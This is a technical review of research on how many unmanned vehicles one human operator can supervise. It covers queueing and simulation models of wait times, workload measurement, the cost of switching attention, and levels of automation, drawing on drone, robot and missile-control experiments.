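With four drones, the mean wait is 10 × 0.67/0.33, or 20 seconds. With five, it is 50 seconds. The fifth drone increases the operator's work by a quarter but makes the wait two and a half times as long. Half of the wait comes from variation in how long interactions last. If every interaction took exactly 10 seconds, the mean waits would be 10 and 25 seconds. A display that prevents the occasional very long interaction may therefore help more than one that shortens every interaction by a second.

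The simplest queueing model overstates the wait for small fleets because its calls come from an unlimited supply of customers and arrive at the same rate however long the line is. A drone cannot call again while it is waiting, so the delay pushes back its next call. With a single drone, the formula gives a wait of 2 seconds even though there is no other drone to wait behind.

A better model for a fixed fleet is the one used for a mechanic who looks after a set number of machines. In the table, each drone works for 50 seconds on average between interactions, each interaction takes 10 seconds on average, and both times vary at random.

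| Drones | Utilisation at 10 s in every 60 | Mean wait, simplest queue | Mean wait, fixed fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2 s | 0 s |
| 2 | 33% | 5 s | 1.7 s |
| 3 | 50% | 10 s | 3.8 s |
| 4 | 67% | 20 s | 6.5 s |
| 5 | 83% | 50 s | 9.9 s |
| 6 | 100% | no limit | 14.2 s |

Waiting drones make fewer calls, so the operator's actual utilisation in the fixed fleet is lower than in the second column, at about 60% with four drones and 72% with five. An organisation that measures only how busy its operators are may read 72% as spare capacity, although part of the slack exists because drones are standing idle.

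The waits in the last column are still too short in one respect, since they assume that the operator notices every call at once.

### Simulating the whole arrangement

No simple formula covers a fleet of different vehicles, an operator who answers some calls before others, and lapses of awareness that depend on how busy she is. Nehme therefore built a discrete-event simulation, a program that moves from one event to the next and keeps track of who is waiting. For each type of vehicle and each type of call it needs the following inputs:

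- how long after an interaction the next call comes
- how long the operator takes to deal with the call, including the time needed to decide
- how often calls come from outside events, such as a new threat area
- the order in which the operator takes waiting calls
- how long calls go unnoticed at each level of utilisation

The first three are probability distributions, which someone has to fit to logs of people using the system or a realistic mock-up. The simulation then gives the operator's utilisation, the vehicles' waiting times and the mission score.

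To collect such logs, Nehme used an online simulator called RESCHU (Research Environment for Supervisory Control of Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles). The operator sends aircraft and underwater vehicles to areas of interest, steers them around threats and searches camera images for a specified object. Seventy-four people each supervised five vehicles for ten minutes. One group had five identical aircraft, another had three aircraft and two slower underwater vehicles, and the third had two aircraft, two underwater vehicles and a high-altitude aircraft that needed only a click when it arrived.

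When Nehme fed the model each group's own logs, its average score, wait and utilisation all fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the observed results. This is a weak test because it shows only that the model can reproduce the data it was given. He then used the second group's logs to predict the results of the other two. The predictions for five identical aircraft again fell within the intervals, but those for the most varied team were less accurate on score and utilisation.

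The operators of the varied team had fewer calls to answer than the group that supplied the logs. They spent longer on each picture, 27.6 seconds against 24.4, and changed which calls they took first. The model still predicted the average wait correctly, but only because the errors from the longer times and the changed order cancelled out.

Nehme also deliberately put errors into the inputs. Errors in the length of interactions distorted the predictions more than errors in the time between calls, and they affected the predicted waits most. The fixed-fleet model behaves similarly. If the rescuer has five drones and her interactions average 11 seconds instead of 10, the mean wait rises by about a fifth, from 9.9 to 12 seconds. An organisation with little time for measurement should therefore time the interactions first.

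The least certain input is how long calls go unnoticed. Nehme assumed that this time is long when the operator is overloaded or has too little to do. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010, *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*) found experimentally that calls tend to go unnoticed for longer when utilisation is high, and that including this relation made the simulation's predictions more accurate.

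The evidence is weaker for an operator with too little to do. Nehme ran the model on older data from people who used two to eight simulated robots to fetch objects. The model underestimated how busy people were with only two robots, because it treated them as overlooking calls when they were making extra work for themselves. It was more accurate for larger robot teams.

*A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, 2009) used a simulation to predict the effect of equipment that its source data did not include. Sixty-four people did the same robot task as in the older data, in four groups of sixteen. One group worked without help, one had software that suggested where to look on the map, one had robots that chose their own destinations unless the operator overruled them within 15 seconds, and one had both aids. The model used only the unaided group's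 logs, altered to reflect what each aid was expected to change.

For the map aid, all the predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals, but Crandall and colleagues had first measured separately that the aid saved people about five seconds per search. They had also scaled the predictions to correct for the model's known errors. For the robots that chose destinations, the model predicted fewer losses in small teams than occurred. People may have trusted the robots too much, but the experiment did not test this, and the model cannot represent trust. With only sixteen people per group, the confidence intervals are also fairly wide, so predictions fall inside them more easily.

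A US Navy team later extended RESCHU to a mission in which one operator defends an oil platform with air, surface and underwater vehicles. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a model in which the operator, the software and the vehicles are each a server with its own queue. One task can lead to another, as when the operator identifies a vessel as hostile and a vehicle must then attack it. The separate queues can show whether work is piling up at the operator or elsewhere, for example because too few vehicles can attack.

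### Choosing the number by the cost of a late answer

However waiting times are modeled, someone still has to decide how much waiting to accept. Nehme points out that neither the original nor the revised fan-out equations can help with this, because they contain no measure of good performance. A late answer may do very little harm if a drone hovers safely while it waits, but Cummings and Mitchell warn that waiting can be extremely hazardous for an underwater vehicle that must surface to communicate.

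The fixed-fleet model can show the benefits and drawbacks of each additional drone. Suppose the rescuer's drones keep searching while she instructs them but stop while they wait, and she counts an answer as late if it takes more than 30 seconds.

| Drones | Average number searching | Share of calls answered late | Late answers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.4% | 4 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 5.2% | 11 |
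| 5 | 4.3 | 9.6% | 25 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 16% | 47 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 36% | 121 |

The average number of drones searching stays below six, the figure from the original equation, however many the operator launches. She can have five drones if she can accept one late answer in ten, but should have three if she can accept only one in forty.

She can also weigh late answers against search time. A fifth drone adds about 41 minutes of searching and 14 late answers per hour. It is worth adding if the harm from each late answer, beyond the time lost in waiting, is less than that of losing about three minutes of one drone's searching. For the sixth drone, the threshold is about a minute and a half. Even four drones may be too many if a late answer can lead to a crash.

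Crandall and colleagues applied the same reasoning to lost robots. They kept the older study's score of objects minus losses but raised the penalty for each loss because better-equipped robots cost more. With eight robots, the two aids together raised the predicted score by 59% if the improved robots cost no more than the old ones, and by 36% if they cost twice as much.

The operator can also choose which vehicles wait. If the rescuer answers a drone heading for a power line before one that is hovering, the delay falls on the drone that can wait more safely. The average wait stays the same, provided that both interactions take about as long. Deadlines are not always the best guide, however. Nehme describes an experiment by Tulga and Sheridan in which people under heavy load did best when they took the most valuable tasks first and ignored how soon each was due.

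## Measuring workload, attention switching and awareness

Utilisation measures how much time an operator spends on tasks, but not how hard the tasks are or what she overlooks the rest of the time. If the rescuer is busy 60% of the time, she might be comfortable or about to lose track of a drone, and her mouse clicks could look the same in both cases. To tell these cases apart, researchers ask operators how heavy their workload feels, question them about what is happening, give them extra tasks or attach sensors to them, though an operator can do well on any of these measures and still miss something important.

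### Ratings

The NASA Task Load Index is a questionnaire that operators fill in after a task to rate its mental, physical and time demands and their own effort, performance and frustration. It takes little time or money to use and works with any vehicle. But it yields only one set of ratings per session, which may not reveal one overwhelming minute among twenty easy ones.

An operator's behaviour can partly replace a workload questionnaire. In *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson had pilots each supervise 12 simulated delivery drones and reroute two or four of them whenever a temporary no-fly zone appeared. A program then used the pilots' behaviour to predict whether each of their workload ratings fell in the upper or lower half of all the ratings. It was right about 76% of the time for effort, 75% for mental demand,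 and 64% to 66% for frustration and time pressure, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The most consistent predictor was how long the pilot took to send the first new route, which includes the time needed to switch attention from the previous task.

Those accuracies are probably too high, because the researchers tried every combination of clues and kept the best, using data from only ten pilots. Under pandemic restrictions, the pilots also spoke their commands to a researcher who worked the controls, so some of the workload fell on someone else. Still, a drone unit can log response time without interrupting anyone.

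Ratings during the task avoid the averaging problem but interrupt the work. In the Wing trial, Adams and colleagues asked pilots to rate seven kinds of workload from 1 to 7 at minutes 3 and 6 of every ten-minute segment. They divided the ratings by 7 to get a percentage, so a pilot who answered 1 to everything scored 14 out of 100. The average of 18 in the busier session was therefore close to the lowest possible score.

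People also differ in what they count as work. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a field exercise run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which two people took turns commanding a swarm. On the day important visitors came to watch, the commander on duty issued a great many orders and rated stress near the top of the scale but workload quite low. The two commanders also disagreed about how much each kind of workload mattered. One gave vision 35% of the total and the other gave it 20%, so identical ratings could have produced different scores.

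### Probes and second jobs

An operator who feels comfortable may not know that something is wrong. To check this, an experimenter can ask probe questions about the situation. Unlike workload ratings, these questions have right answers, and they can test perception (what is there), comprehension (what it means) or prediction (what will happen next).

The Wing pilots answered three probes in each segment. For the comprehension probe, they identified the aircraft in the outer ring of the traffic display that was behaving most erratically. For the two prediction probes, they said whether they expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes and whether its operability would change in the next two. When no aircraft posed a problem, the experimenters accepted any aircraft on the display as a correct answer to the comprehension probe. The correct answer to both prediction probes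 was nearly always "no", so a pilot could have scored well by saying it every time. The questions never changed, so a pilot who heard them six times an hour would learn what to check.

None of the probes tested perception, which an experimenter can test directly by changing something on the display and seeing whether the operator reports it. In two experiments, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser measured this kind of change detection separately from both situation awareness and workload (*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*).

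A secondary task, such as the sums and Tetris that Crandall and colleagues used, shows how close an operator is to her limit only if it competes for whatever she is short of. A rescuer who has no time left to look at pictures may still be able to listen for a call sign on the radio, so a perfect radio score would be misleading. Tetris does compete for her visual attention, but she may neglect the drones to keep up with the game. A better choice is a real duty that she already ranks last, such as answering routine messages. Slower replies give an early warning without adding an artificial task, though they don't show whether she is giving her spare attention to the right thing.

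### Estimating workload from the body

Sensors can record continuously without the operator having to answer questions. Many sensor-based systems estimate only cognitive workload. Heard and Adams developed an algorithm, which Adams's group at Oregon State University uses, that estimates several components of workload separately and adds them up. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (Giolando and Adams, 2025) lists the measurements used for each component.

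| Component | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Cognitive | Heart rate and its variability, pupil size, blink timing, noise level |
| Visual | Pupil size and activity, blinks, where the eyes rest and how they move |
| Speech | Loudness, pitch and rate of speech, frequency content of the voice |
| Auditory | Noise level, frequency content of the sound |
| Gross motor | Heart rate, breathing rate, posture, body movement |
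| Fine motor | Arm and body movement, muscle activity in the forearms |
| Tactile | Body movement, muscle activity in the forearms |

The operator wears a chest strap, eye-tracking glasses, a headset microphone, and bands on the forearms, and a noise meter sits on the table. The software then works through these steps:

1. It takes 30 seconds of each measurement and calculates the mean, the variance, the average change from one second to the next, and the overall slope. The last two show whether heart rate, for example, is rising, which matters because some people's hearts always beat faster than others'.
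2. A separate neural network for each component turns these figures into an estimate, usually every five seconds.
3. It adds the components with equal weight and rescales the total to run from 0 to 100.
4. It sorts the total into a state. In the Wing trial, a score below 20 meant underload, 20 to 59 meant normal workload, and 60 or more meant overload.

The threshold for underload is not settled. The DARPA exercise used 25, based on earlier results with the algorithm. In one group of Wing sessions, the pilots' average workload fell to 24.5 during the last quiet segment, which is underload by the DARPA threshold but normal by the other.

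Supervisory work is mostly visual and cognitive, so adding the components can hide an overload. An operator who sits still and says nothing may get a normal total even when there is too much to look at in the time available. Anyone using the algorithm to judge a ratio of vehicles to operators should therefore check the visual and cognitive estimates separately.

Another problem is that the sensors estimate what an analyst's model would give. Nobody can observe a person's true workload, so the developers trained the networks on the output of IMPRINT Pro, a modelling tool in which an analyst lists each task and assigns it a load, such as 4.0 for speech in a conversation. In the Wing trial, a model built with the same tool predicted an average workload of 78 for the lighter sessions and 92 for the busier one, both well into overload, while the sensors gave about 29 in each. The pilots' own ratings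 were also low, so the prediction was probably wrong in that case, but the disagreement is large for two methods that rely on the same tool.

Stress also raises heart and breathing rates. At the start of the DARPA demonstration for visitors, the algorithm put the commander's physical workload at 61, although the commander was hardly exerting themselves. The virtual-reality headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams, Hamell and Walker couldn't measure visual workload, the component most relevant to a commander in virtual reality, and used an average from a model instead. The noise meter failed during every session, and they replaced its missing readings with random values drawn around the average of the good ones. An earlier version of the algorithm took speech workload from a fixed model that ignored differences between people, and *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent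 Human-Robot Systems* (2025) describes a replacement that uses voice recordings.

By the time an estimate shows overload, performance may already have dropped. Giolando and Adams tried to predict overload, using 64 people who each spent 52.5 minutes supervising a simulated aircraft while walking between two workstations. Their model used four minutes of past estimates to predict overall workload. Its predictions had a correlation with the reference values of 0.68 one minute ahead and 0.57 four minutes ahead, compared with 0.54 and 0.14 for assuming that workload would stay the same. Four minutes' warning would allow time to pass some vehicles to a colleague, but the result may not carry over to real operations. The task's difficulty changed every 7.5 minutes, and the model may have partly learned the timetable. The reference values also came from IMPRINT Pro, a human performance modeling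 tool.

### The cost of each switch

Goodrich and others added the time taken by each switch to the fan-out equation. If the rescuer needs 3 seconds to reorient herself before each 10-second interaction, the estimated number of drones she can control falls from six to just under five (50/13 + 1). Timing interactions from the first mouse click leaves out those 3 seconds.

Squire and Parasuraman (2010), in *Effects of automation and task load on task switching during human supervision*, measured how much time people lost by switching tasks in a simulated game of capture the flag. People supervised four or eight semi-autonomous robots and chose for themselves what to do next. They acted faster when they repeated the same kind of task than when they switched to another. Switching took longer when the robots were more highly automated, but the number of robots did not affect the time lost.

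The finding about automation suggests that better autopilots may raise the number of vehicles per operator by less than buyers hope. Suppose a better autopilot doubles the rescuer's neglect time to 100 seconds, but each interaction takes 15 seconds instead of 10 because she has been less involved. The estimate then rises from six drones to 7.7, whereas it would have risen to 11 if interactions still took 10 seconds. These numbers are invented, and measuring the penalty in a real system would require timing its operators. The finding about robot numbers is more encouraging, but it covers only a single doubling. It also concerns only the penalty for each switch, and an operator with eight vehicles may well have to switch more often.

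Software could reduce delays by choosing which vehicle the operator helps next. Suppose two robots have stopped, one needing 10 seconds of help and the other 40. If the operator starts with the quicker repair, the average wait for help to begin is 5 seconds. In the opposite order, it is 20. *Task switching and single vs multiple alarms* reports two experiments on this kind of assistance. In one, people saw alarms for every robot in trouble, one alarm at a time in order of arrival, or no alarms. The other used faults of varying difficulty and added a condition that showed the quickest repair first. In both, people did worse than the theory predicted when the software directed them to a particular robot.

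Lewis, Chien and colleagues reanalysed such experiments in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* because people had not improved even when the guidance pointed them to a demonstrably better order. One possible reason is that the guidance took away their choice of when to switch, which would have let them finish a thought first. This remains a hypothesis, but it suggests that people will follow a queue calculated for a machine less well than the calculation assumes.

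The operator has no such choice when she is interrupted. *Team task switching* (2016), a review of research on how people and teams move between tasks, uses the term resumption lag for the time a person needs to get back into a task after leaving it. When the rescuer returns to a drone after a radio call, she has to remember which part of the slope it was searching and what she was about to tell it. She may also miss changes that happened while she was away. People often fail to notice a change that happens while they are looking elsewhere (change blindness), because they don't see the movement that would have caught their eye. A battery symbol that turned amber two minutes ago looks like any other amber symbol. With a list of what has changed since she last checked the drone, she would not have to rely on memory.

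### When the number of vehicles changes

Most experiments give each person a fixed number of vehicles, whereas a real fleet shrinks when drones fail and grows when replacements arrive. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect an observer. In two online studies with 34 people in all, each person watched seven-second clips of drones in four colours flying across a map. Between two and four seconds into each clip, one drone vanished. The person then reported its colour and rated the workload from 1 to 7.

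In the first study, 16 people watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the swarm size changed by two or stayed the same from one clip to the next. People rated their workload the same or higher after a decrease than after no change, and the same or lower after an increase. Accuracy hardly depended on the direction of the change. The second study, with 18 people and swarms of 8 to 24 drones, found much the same for changes of four drones, although the effect of a decrease was weaker. With changes of eight or more, the workload differences disappeared, but accuracy fell after an increase and improved after a decrease.

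Hunt and colleagues interpret the higher ratings after small decreases as workload left over from the larger swarm, and suggest that a large change makes people reset. A simpler explanation may be that someone who has just given 20 drones a 6 also gives 18 drones a 6 because the two clips look alike. That would produce the same pattern without lingering strain, and it fits with accuracy staying level. However, several participants described relief mixed with continuing effort after a decrease, which somewhat supports the original interpretation. The researchers call the results for small changes modest.

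The task leaves out most of what makes supervision hard. The watchers gave no orders, switched between no vehicles and never had to return to one they had left. They knew that a drone would vanish in every clip, so they had no long wait in which attention could drift. Hunt and colleagues also point out that software could report a real failure and leave the operator to decide what to do about it. They nevertheless suggest adding drones a few at a time to ease the operator in, and making a large change when workload needs resetting. Adding drones gradually is harmless, but a large change is risky if it is an increase, because accuracy fell with large increases. A unit that loses two drones out of twenty can reasonably assume that its operator won't feel much immediate relief, but it shouldn't derive a rest schedule from seven-second clips.

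### Too little to do

Operators of highly automated vehicles may spend most of a shift waiting. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) cites a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy showing that people cannot forget a task once a machine has taken it over. Monitoring the machine becomes an extra duty, and people are poor at monitoring for long periods. A drone that flies itself perfectly for months therefore still takes up some attention, and it may get less than it needs when it fails.

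Short experiments are poorly suited to studying underload. In Giolando and Adams's underload condition, a person had one warning light or gauge to correct, one radio request to answer and a few minutes of manual control in 7.5 minutes. That is a quiet period, but it doesn't reproduce the monotony of a night shift. In the hour-long Wing sessions, the sensor estimates drifted downward over the three uneventful segments. In a longer session, they might have kept falling, or the pilots might have found something else to do.

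Low physiological estimates of workload are also ambiguous, because they may come from a pilot who is calmly watching a quiet sky or from one whose attention has drifted. Eye tracking can help tell them apart. In the lighter Wing sessions, about 30% of the pilots' glances fell outside the four displays, compared with 23% in the busier one. Some of those glances went to paper instructions, so this isn't proof of boredom, but a share that grows over a six-hour watch would be a warning sign.

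Giving an underloaded operator more vehicles may not help if those vehicles also need no attention, but varying the workload might. Hunt and colleagues cite research on drone control in which people performed better when their workload varied than when it stayed constant. A unit could alternate quiet watches with work that requires decisions, although the extra switching would add its own burden.

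### When workload looks normal and the operator misses the event

A few Wing pilots were slow to react to the new weather report, although their workload looked normal and the study rated the pilots' awareness as good to very good. They had not paused deliveries when the prediction probes began, more than two minutes after the report, probably because they hadn't noticed it.

The display made this easy to miss. The weather appeared as a line of aviation code, and in the lighter sessions the new line differed from the old one only in its time stamp and its wind group, which went from 16012KT to 17022KT, a rise from 12 to 22 knots. No alarm sounded, though most pilots had been told roughly when to expect a new report. Of the time pilots spent looking at the four displays, 71% went to crewed air traffic and 5% to the weather. Their instructions gave them good reason to watch the traffic, so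 a low workload score could not have revealed the problem.

A test for this kind of failure has to measure directly whether the operator notices. The experimenter picks an event that requires action but triggers no alarm, places it on the display operators look at least often, and introduces it without warning, preferably after a long quiet stretch or while something else is happening. The eye tracker records when the operator first looks at the changed item, and the system log records when she acts. If she never looked, the display or her scanning pattern needs to change. If she looked but did nothing, she may not have understood what she saw, and a clearer message or more training is more likely to help. The delay between the event and her first look also directly measures the situation-awareness wait time, which researchers using a simulator otherwise have to infer from missing mouse clicks.

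Such a test also needs many events. The six Wing pilots faced twelve weather changes between them. If pilots in general fail to notice one such change in ten in time, and each miss is independent, there is a 28% chance that they would miss none of the twelve. To bring that chance below 5%, the experimenter would need at least 29 changes.

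## Deciding how much each vehicle does on its own

An operator can safely miss an event that the vehicle can handle alone. The number of vehicles she can supervise therefore depends on which decisions they make without her and what they do when she doesn't respond. In the experiments below, the operator still deals with vehicles one at a time, and the workable number ranges from one to about fifteen.

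### One decision at six levels

Suppose a helicopter enters the valley that the rescuer is searching, so drone 3 needs a new route. Sheridan and Verplank's report on undersea machines proposed a ten-level scale for dividing such a decision between a person and a computer. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* merges the ten levels into six. The table applies these six levels to drone 3's new route.

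| Level | Original scale | What happens to drone 3 |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | The rescuer draws the new route herself |
| II | 2 | Software lists all the possible routes and she picks one |
| III | 3 | Software offers a shortlist and she picks one |
| IV | 4–5 | Software proposes one route, and the drone flies it if she approves |
| V | 6 | Software proposes one route, and the drone flies it unless she objects within, say, 15 seconds |
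| VI | 7–10 | Software chooses the route and the drone flies it |

Level IV is management by consent and level V is management by exception. Both can show the rescuer the same proposed route and the same two buttons, but they differ when the rescuer is busy with another drone and presses neither. Under consent, drone 3 stays on its old route, which may lead toward the helicopter. Under exception, it takes the new route, which may lead into a power line.

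Consent is therefore the cautious choice only where doing nothing is safe. It also takes time, because the operator has to look at every proposal before anything happens. Exception saves that time, but some proposals will take effect before she has seen them. In the fixed-fleet queueing model used earlier, about a quarter of the calls from five drones wait more than 15 seconds for an answer. If she had 15 seconds to veto each proposed route, many of the routes in those calls would take effect before she saw them.

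A single vehicle can have several levels of automation at once. Drone 3 may hold its height without human input (VI), propose its own routes (IV) and leave every doubtful picture to the rescuer (I). The same review therefore gives each study separate levels for steering, navigation and mission management. All the studies fully automated steering, so any difference in the number of vehicles per operator must come from navigation, mission management or the task itself.

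In a 2011 simulator study, Calhoun and colleagues varied the level of automation for two linked jobs: assigning camera tasks to aircraft and planning the aircraft's routes. Participants did both jobs better when the levels matched. A likely reason is that when assignments need approval but routes go ahead unless vetoed, the operator has to remember each time whether not responding means yes or no.

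### Up to four aircraft

Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) studied the step from one aircraft to two. In their simulation of small reconnaissance aircraft like the Shadow, one person did both the navigation and the camera work. With no help beyond basic flight control, that person could not manage more than one aircraft. Audible alerts improved performance only on the tasks they were attached to. Automating a task such as navigation improved performance on that task and on the ones the operator still did by hand, presumably because it freed the operator's eyes as well as hands. Dixon and colleagues concluded that one person could fully control two aircraft if the automation was reliable.

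Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had one person control one to four simulated aircraft on a mission to find targets. They compared manual control, consent and exception, and varied how often the software's advice was right. Consent gave the best performance. In the 2007 review, which combines this experiment with a 2004 follow-up, consent also produced the best situation awareness ratings and the most trust in the software with up to four aircraft. When the software was less reliable, trust fell further as the number of aircraft rose, but it fell less if the operator took an active part in planning.

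The strike-aircraft experiment described earlier seems to contradict this, because management by exception scored best there on several measures. Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. An operator who forgot to approve a shot could miss its time window, which automatic firing prevented. But automatic firing also led to more friendly targets being destroyed by mistake, which requiring consent is meant to prevent.

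Requiring the operator's consent does not always prevent mistakes. Dunlap (2006) built a system for combat drones in which the software proposed targets and routes and the operator could accept, reject or replace each plan. He tested four, six and eight aircraft and settled on four. In one experiment, operators had become, in his words, "attenuated to automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and under the higher levels of automation they attacked more things they should have left alone.

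### Twelve missiles, and then sixteen

The study with the most separately controlled weapons used a simulator of the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that its controllers can redirect in flight. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles while handling secondary tasks of varying difficulty. The missiles flew and navigated by themselves, and the operator's main job was to send one to any urgent new target that appeared.

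Cummings (2004) describes the two screens in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*. One showed the missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar for each missile's launch, impact and remaining fuel. The other had a table of which missiles could still reach which targets, and a chat box where superiors sent orders and asked questions, such as how many missiles would have hit by a given time.

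With 16 missiles, the operators did significantly worse on three performance measures and on situation awareness. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they manage 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11. Performance also fell when operators were busy more than about 70% of the time, and Cummings and Guerlain proposed this level as a general threshold for deciding how many staff a system needs.

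The threshold is easy to apply, and would give the rescuer four drones. But it can be misused easily, because it came from people doing one kind of task on one simulator, and because it is an average that could hide a minute when three missiles need retargeting at once. Twelve is the largest tested number of missiles that people managed well. Nobody tested 13, 14 or 15, so the exact breaking point above twelve is unknown.

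Many operators in the Navy tests also wasted capacity by answering all their chat messages before dealing with an urgent retargeting order, although the experimenters had told everyone repeatedly that retargeting came first and chat last. Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still answering messages ten seconds after such an order arrived, and those people tended to score lower overall (a correlation of -0.29). She calls this analysis exploratory because the experiment was not designed to test it. She also reports no significant difference in awareness between levels of workload, while the 2007 paper reports a loss of awareness with 16 missiles. The two analyses may have divided the data differently, but the awareness result is less certain than the performance results.

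### Five aircraft among other traffic

In civil airspace, operators must also avoid other aircraft, a job the missile controllers didn't have. For *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center tested 15 active-duty drone pilots (the paper's abstract says 16). Each pilot flew 40-minute scenarios with one, three and five simulated Reapers, in an order that varied between pilots.

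The pilots chose from 18 targets, sent an aircraft to circle each one for four or five minutes, timed it with an on-screen stopwatch and then sent it on. Twice in each scenario, they received an order to take photographs with the one aircraft that had a camera. Six times, another aircraft came into conflict with one of theirs. A yellow alert left time to talk to air traffic control first, while a red one required immediate action. The display coloured the headings and altitudes to avoid, but the pilots had to choose and send the manoeuvre.

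| Aircraft per pilot | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts in which separation was lost | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Time off course after avoiding traffic | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Extra time circling each target | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Targets completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Targets completed per aircraft | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The pilots kept clear of traffic almost as well with five aircraft as with one. Two losses in 89 conflicts are too few to rank the conditions, since the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to nearly 8%. Only one of the three losses came from a late response, and the other two happened because the pilots turned back to their route too soon.

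When a single conflict arose, the number of aircraft did not significantly affect the pilots' response time. When two aircraft were in conflict at once, the pilots usually dealt first with the one already on their main display, and the other waited about 30 seconds. They sometimes noticed the second conflict only when its alert turned red. The scenarios never put three aircraft in conflict at once, so they don't show how close to the limit those 30 seconds were.

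Performance suffered most on tasks without alarms, where the pilots had to remember when a target's time was up and when it was safe to return to the route. With five aircraft, the extra circling took up roughly 45 of the 200 minutes of total flying time. The fourth and fifth aircraft together added only 3.4 completed targets. The numbers in the third row of the table would probably be much smaller if software kept track of the time, and the pilots asked for that kind of help.

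Comparing one aircraft with three slightly overstates the benefit of using three. A single aircraft had to handle both photography orders and all the ordinary targets, but in a group of three, two could continue with the ordinary targets while the third took photographs.

In interviews, the pilots said they could comfortably handle about three aircraft. About 70% of them would have accepted automatic avoidance of threats that called for immediate action, where waiting for consent is dangerous because doing nothing leads to a collision. For severe conflicts, they also wanted the software to fill in a recommended manoeuvre for them to approve.

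### Watching fifteen, controlling three

In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) tested the two halves of the job separately, beginning with health monitoring, which means checking that the engine, communications and other systems are working. Five experienced military operators first checked five simulated aircraft against a paper list of acceptable values, one aircraft at a time. One check took five minutes, and finding the source of a fault took 13 minutes on average. The operators found this exhausting within an hour and couldn't imagine adding a sixth aircraft.

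The researchers then improved the display step by step, with at least a month between steps, and the same five people came back each time:

- Showing every aircraft at once and marking abnormal values let operators detect most faults within about 5 seconds, and they managed ten aircraft.
- Grouping the values into four categories per aircraft took them to about 16. They felt they were losing control when the seventeenth arrived.
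- Replacing the categories with one icon per aircraft on the map, plus an alarm for straying off route, gave 15 to 17.
- Adding graphs of each value over time helped them find the source of a fault in under five minutes in 95% of cases, but the number they could supervise fell back to ten.

In the last step, the operators had a better tool and did more useful work with it, so they had less time for additional aircraft. Anyone comparing the two systems only by the ratio of aircraft to operators would have preferred the one in which faults went undiagnosed for longer. Porat and colleagues settled on 15 as the number of aircraft one person can supervise efficiently, but that figure applies only to health monitoring.

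In a second study, ten operators used the aircraft to follow a moving vehicle through a simulated town. They kept a camera locked on it 42% of the time with two linked aircraft, compared with 31% with one. The software flew the second aircraft in a fixed relation to the first, so each operator still controlled only one camera at a time. With three aircraft, they had to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline within four minutes. Seven of the ten gave up before the end, and the other three only partly succeeded.

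With additional tools, operators could manage three aircraft on a narrower task. They could make a camera follow a set path or link one aircraft to another, and they missed about 3% of the vehicles while watching the entrances of one building. With four aircraft, they felt lost, and some ignored the fourth. Porat and colleagues conclude that three is the limit and recommend planning for two, with a third only on demand. Two is the better number to plan for, since most of their operators failed the broader task with three.

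The same team tested people with slow ground robots that patrolled a border fence. Three soldiers each drove one robot while watching for hazards, and they missed 6% of obstacles and 5% of hazards on the fence. When they only watched the cameras of five robots, they missed 4% of obstacles and 3% of hazards. Three people are too few to establish a rate, but giving up the driving apparently helped them more than the four extra robots hurt.

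### The results side by side

In the table, N is the largest number that the experimenters or the operators judged workable.

| Task | Automation | N | What broke first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating and using the camera on small aircraft | Basic flight control only | 1 | No capacity left for a second aircraft |
| The same | Reliable autopilot or audible alerts | 2 | Performance under high workload; tasks without an alert |
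| Finding targets | Software proposes, operator approves | 4 | Trust, when the advice was unreliable |
| Attacking with combat drones | Software proposes, operator approves | 4 | Checking of proposals |
| Circling targets among other traffic | Autopilot, traffic alerts and guidance | 3 | Anything without an alarm, such as ending a task on time |
| Guarding a building | Automatic flight, camera tools | 2–3 | Following several video pictures at once |
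| Redirecting missiles | Missiles fly and navigate alone | 12 | Retargeting performance and awareness, at 16 |
| Monitoring the health of aircraft | Software marks abnormal values | 15 | Sense of control, at about 17 |

The number of vehicles rises with the automation, but the task also changes from study to study. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* interprets the studies it collected as showing two levels, with four or five vehicles under management by consent and eight to twelve under management by exception. Its own data only partly support this. In the missile study, the operator still approved each retargeting, so mission decisions were managed by consent. That study differed from the others because the operator did not have to navigate the missiles, which were one-way weapons with limited fuel and left little time for anyone to interfere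 with them.

The largest number of vehicles one operator can manage is not necessarily the best number. A model based on simulated combat drones, which scored performance on fuel use, missed targets and delays, predicted the best results with two to four drones and a marked decline beyond about five.

### Why more automation can make results worse

If software is sometimes wrong, the operator also has to catch its errors. In the Ruff study, operators' distrust of unreliable advice grew with the number of aircraft, so it was greatest when they had the least time to check. In the Dixon experiments, performance dropped as workload rose even when the automation never failed.

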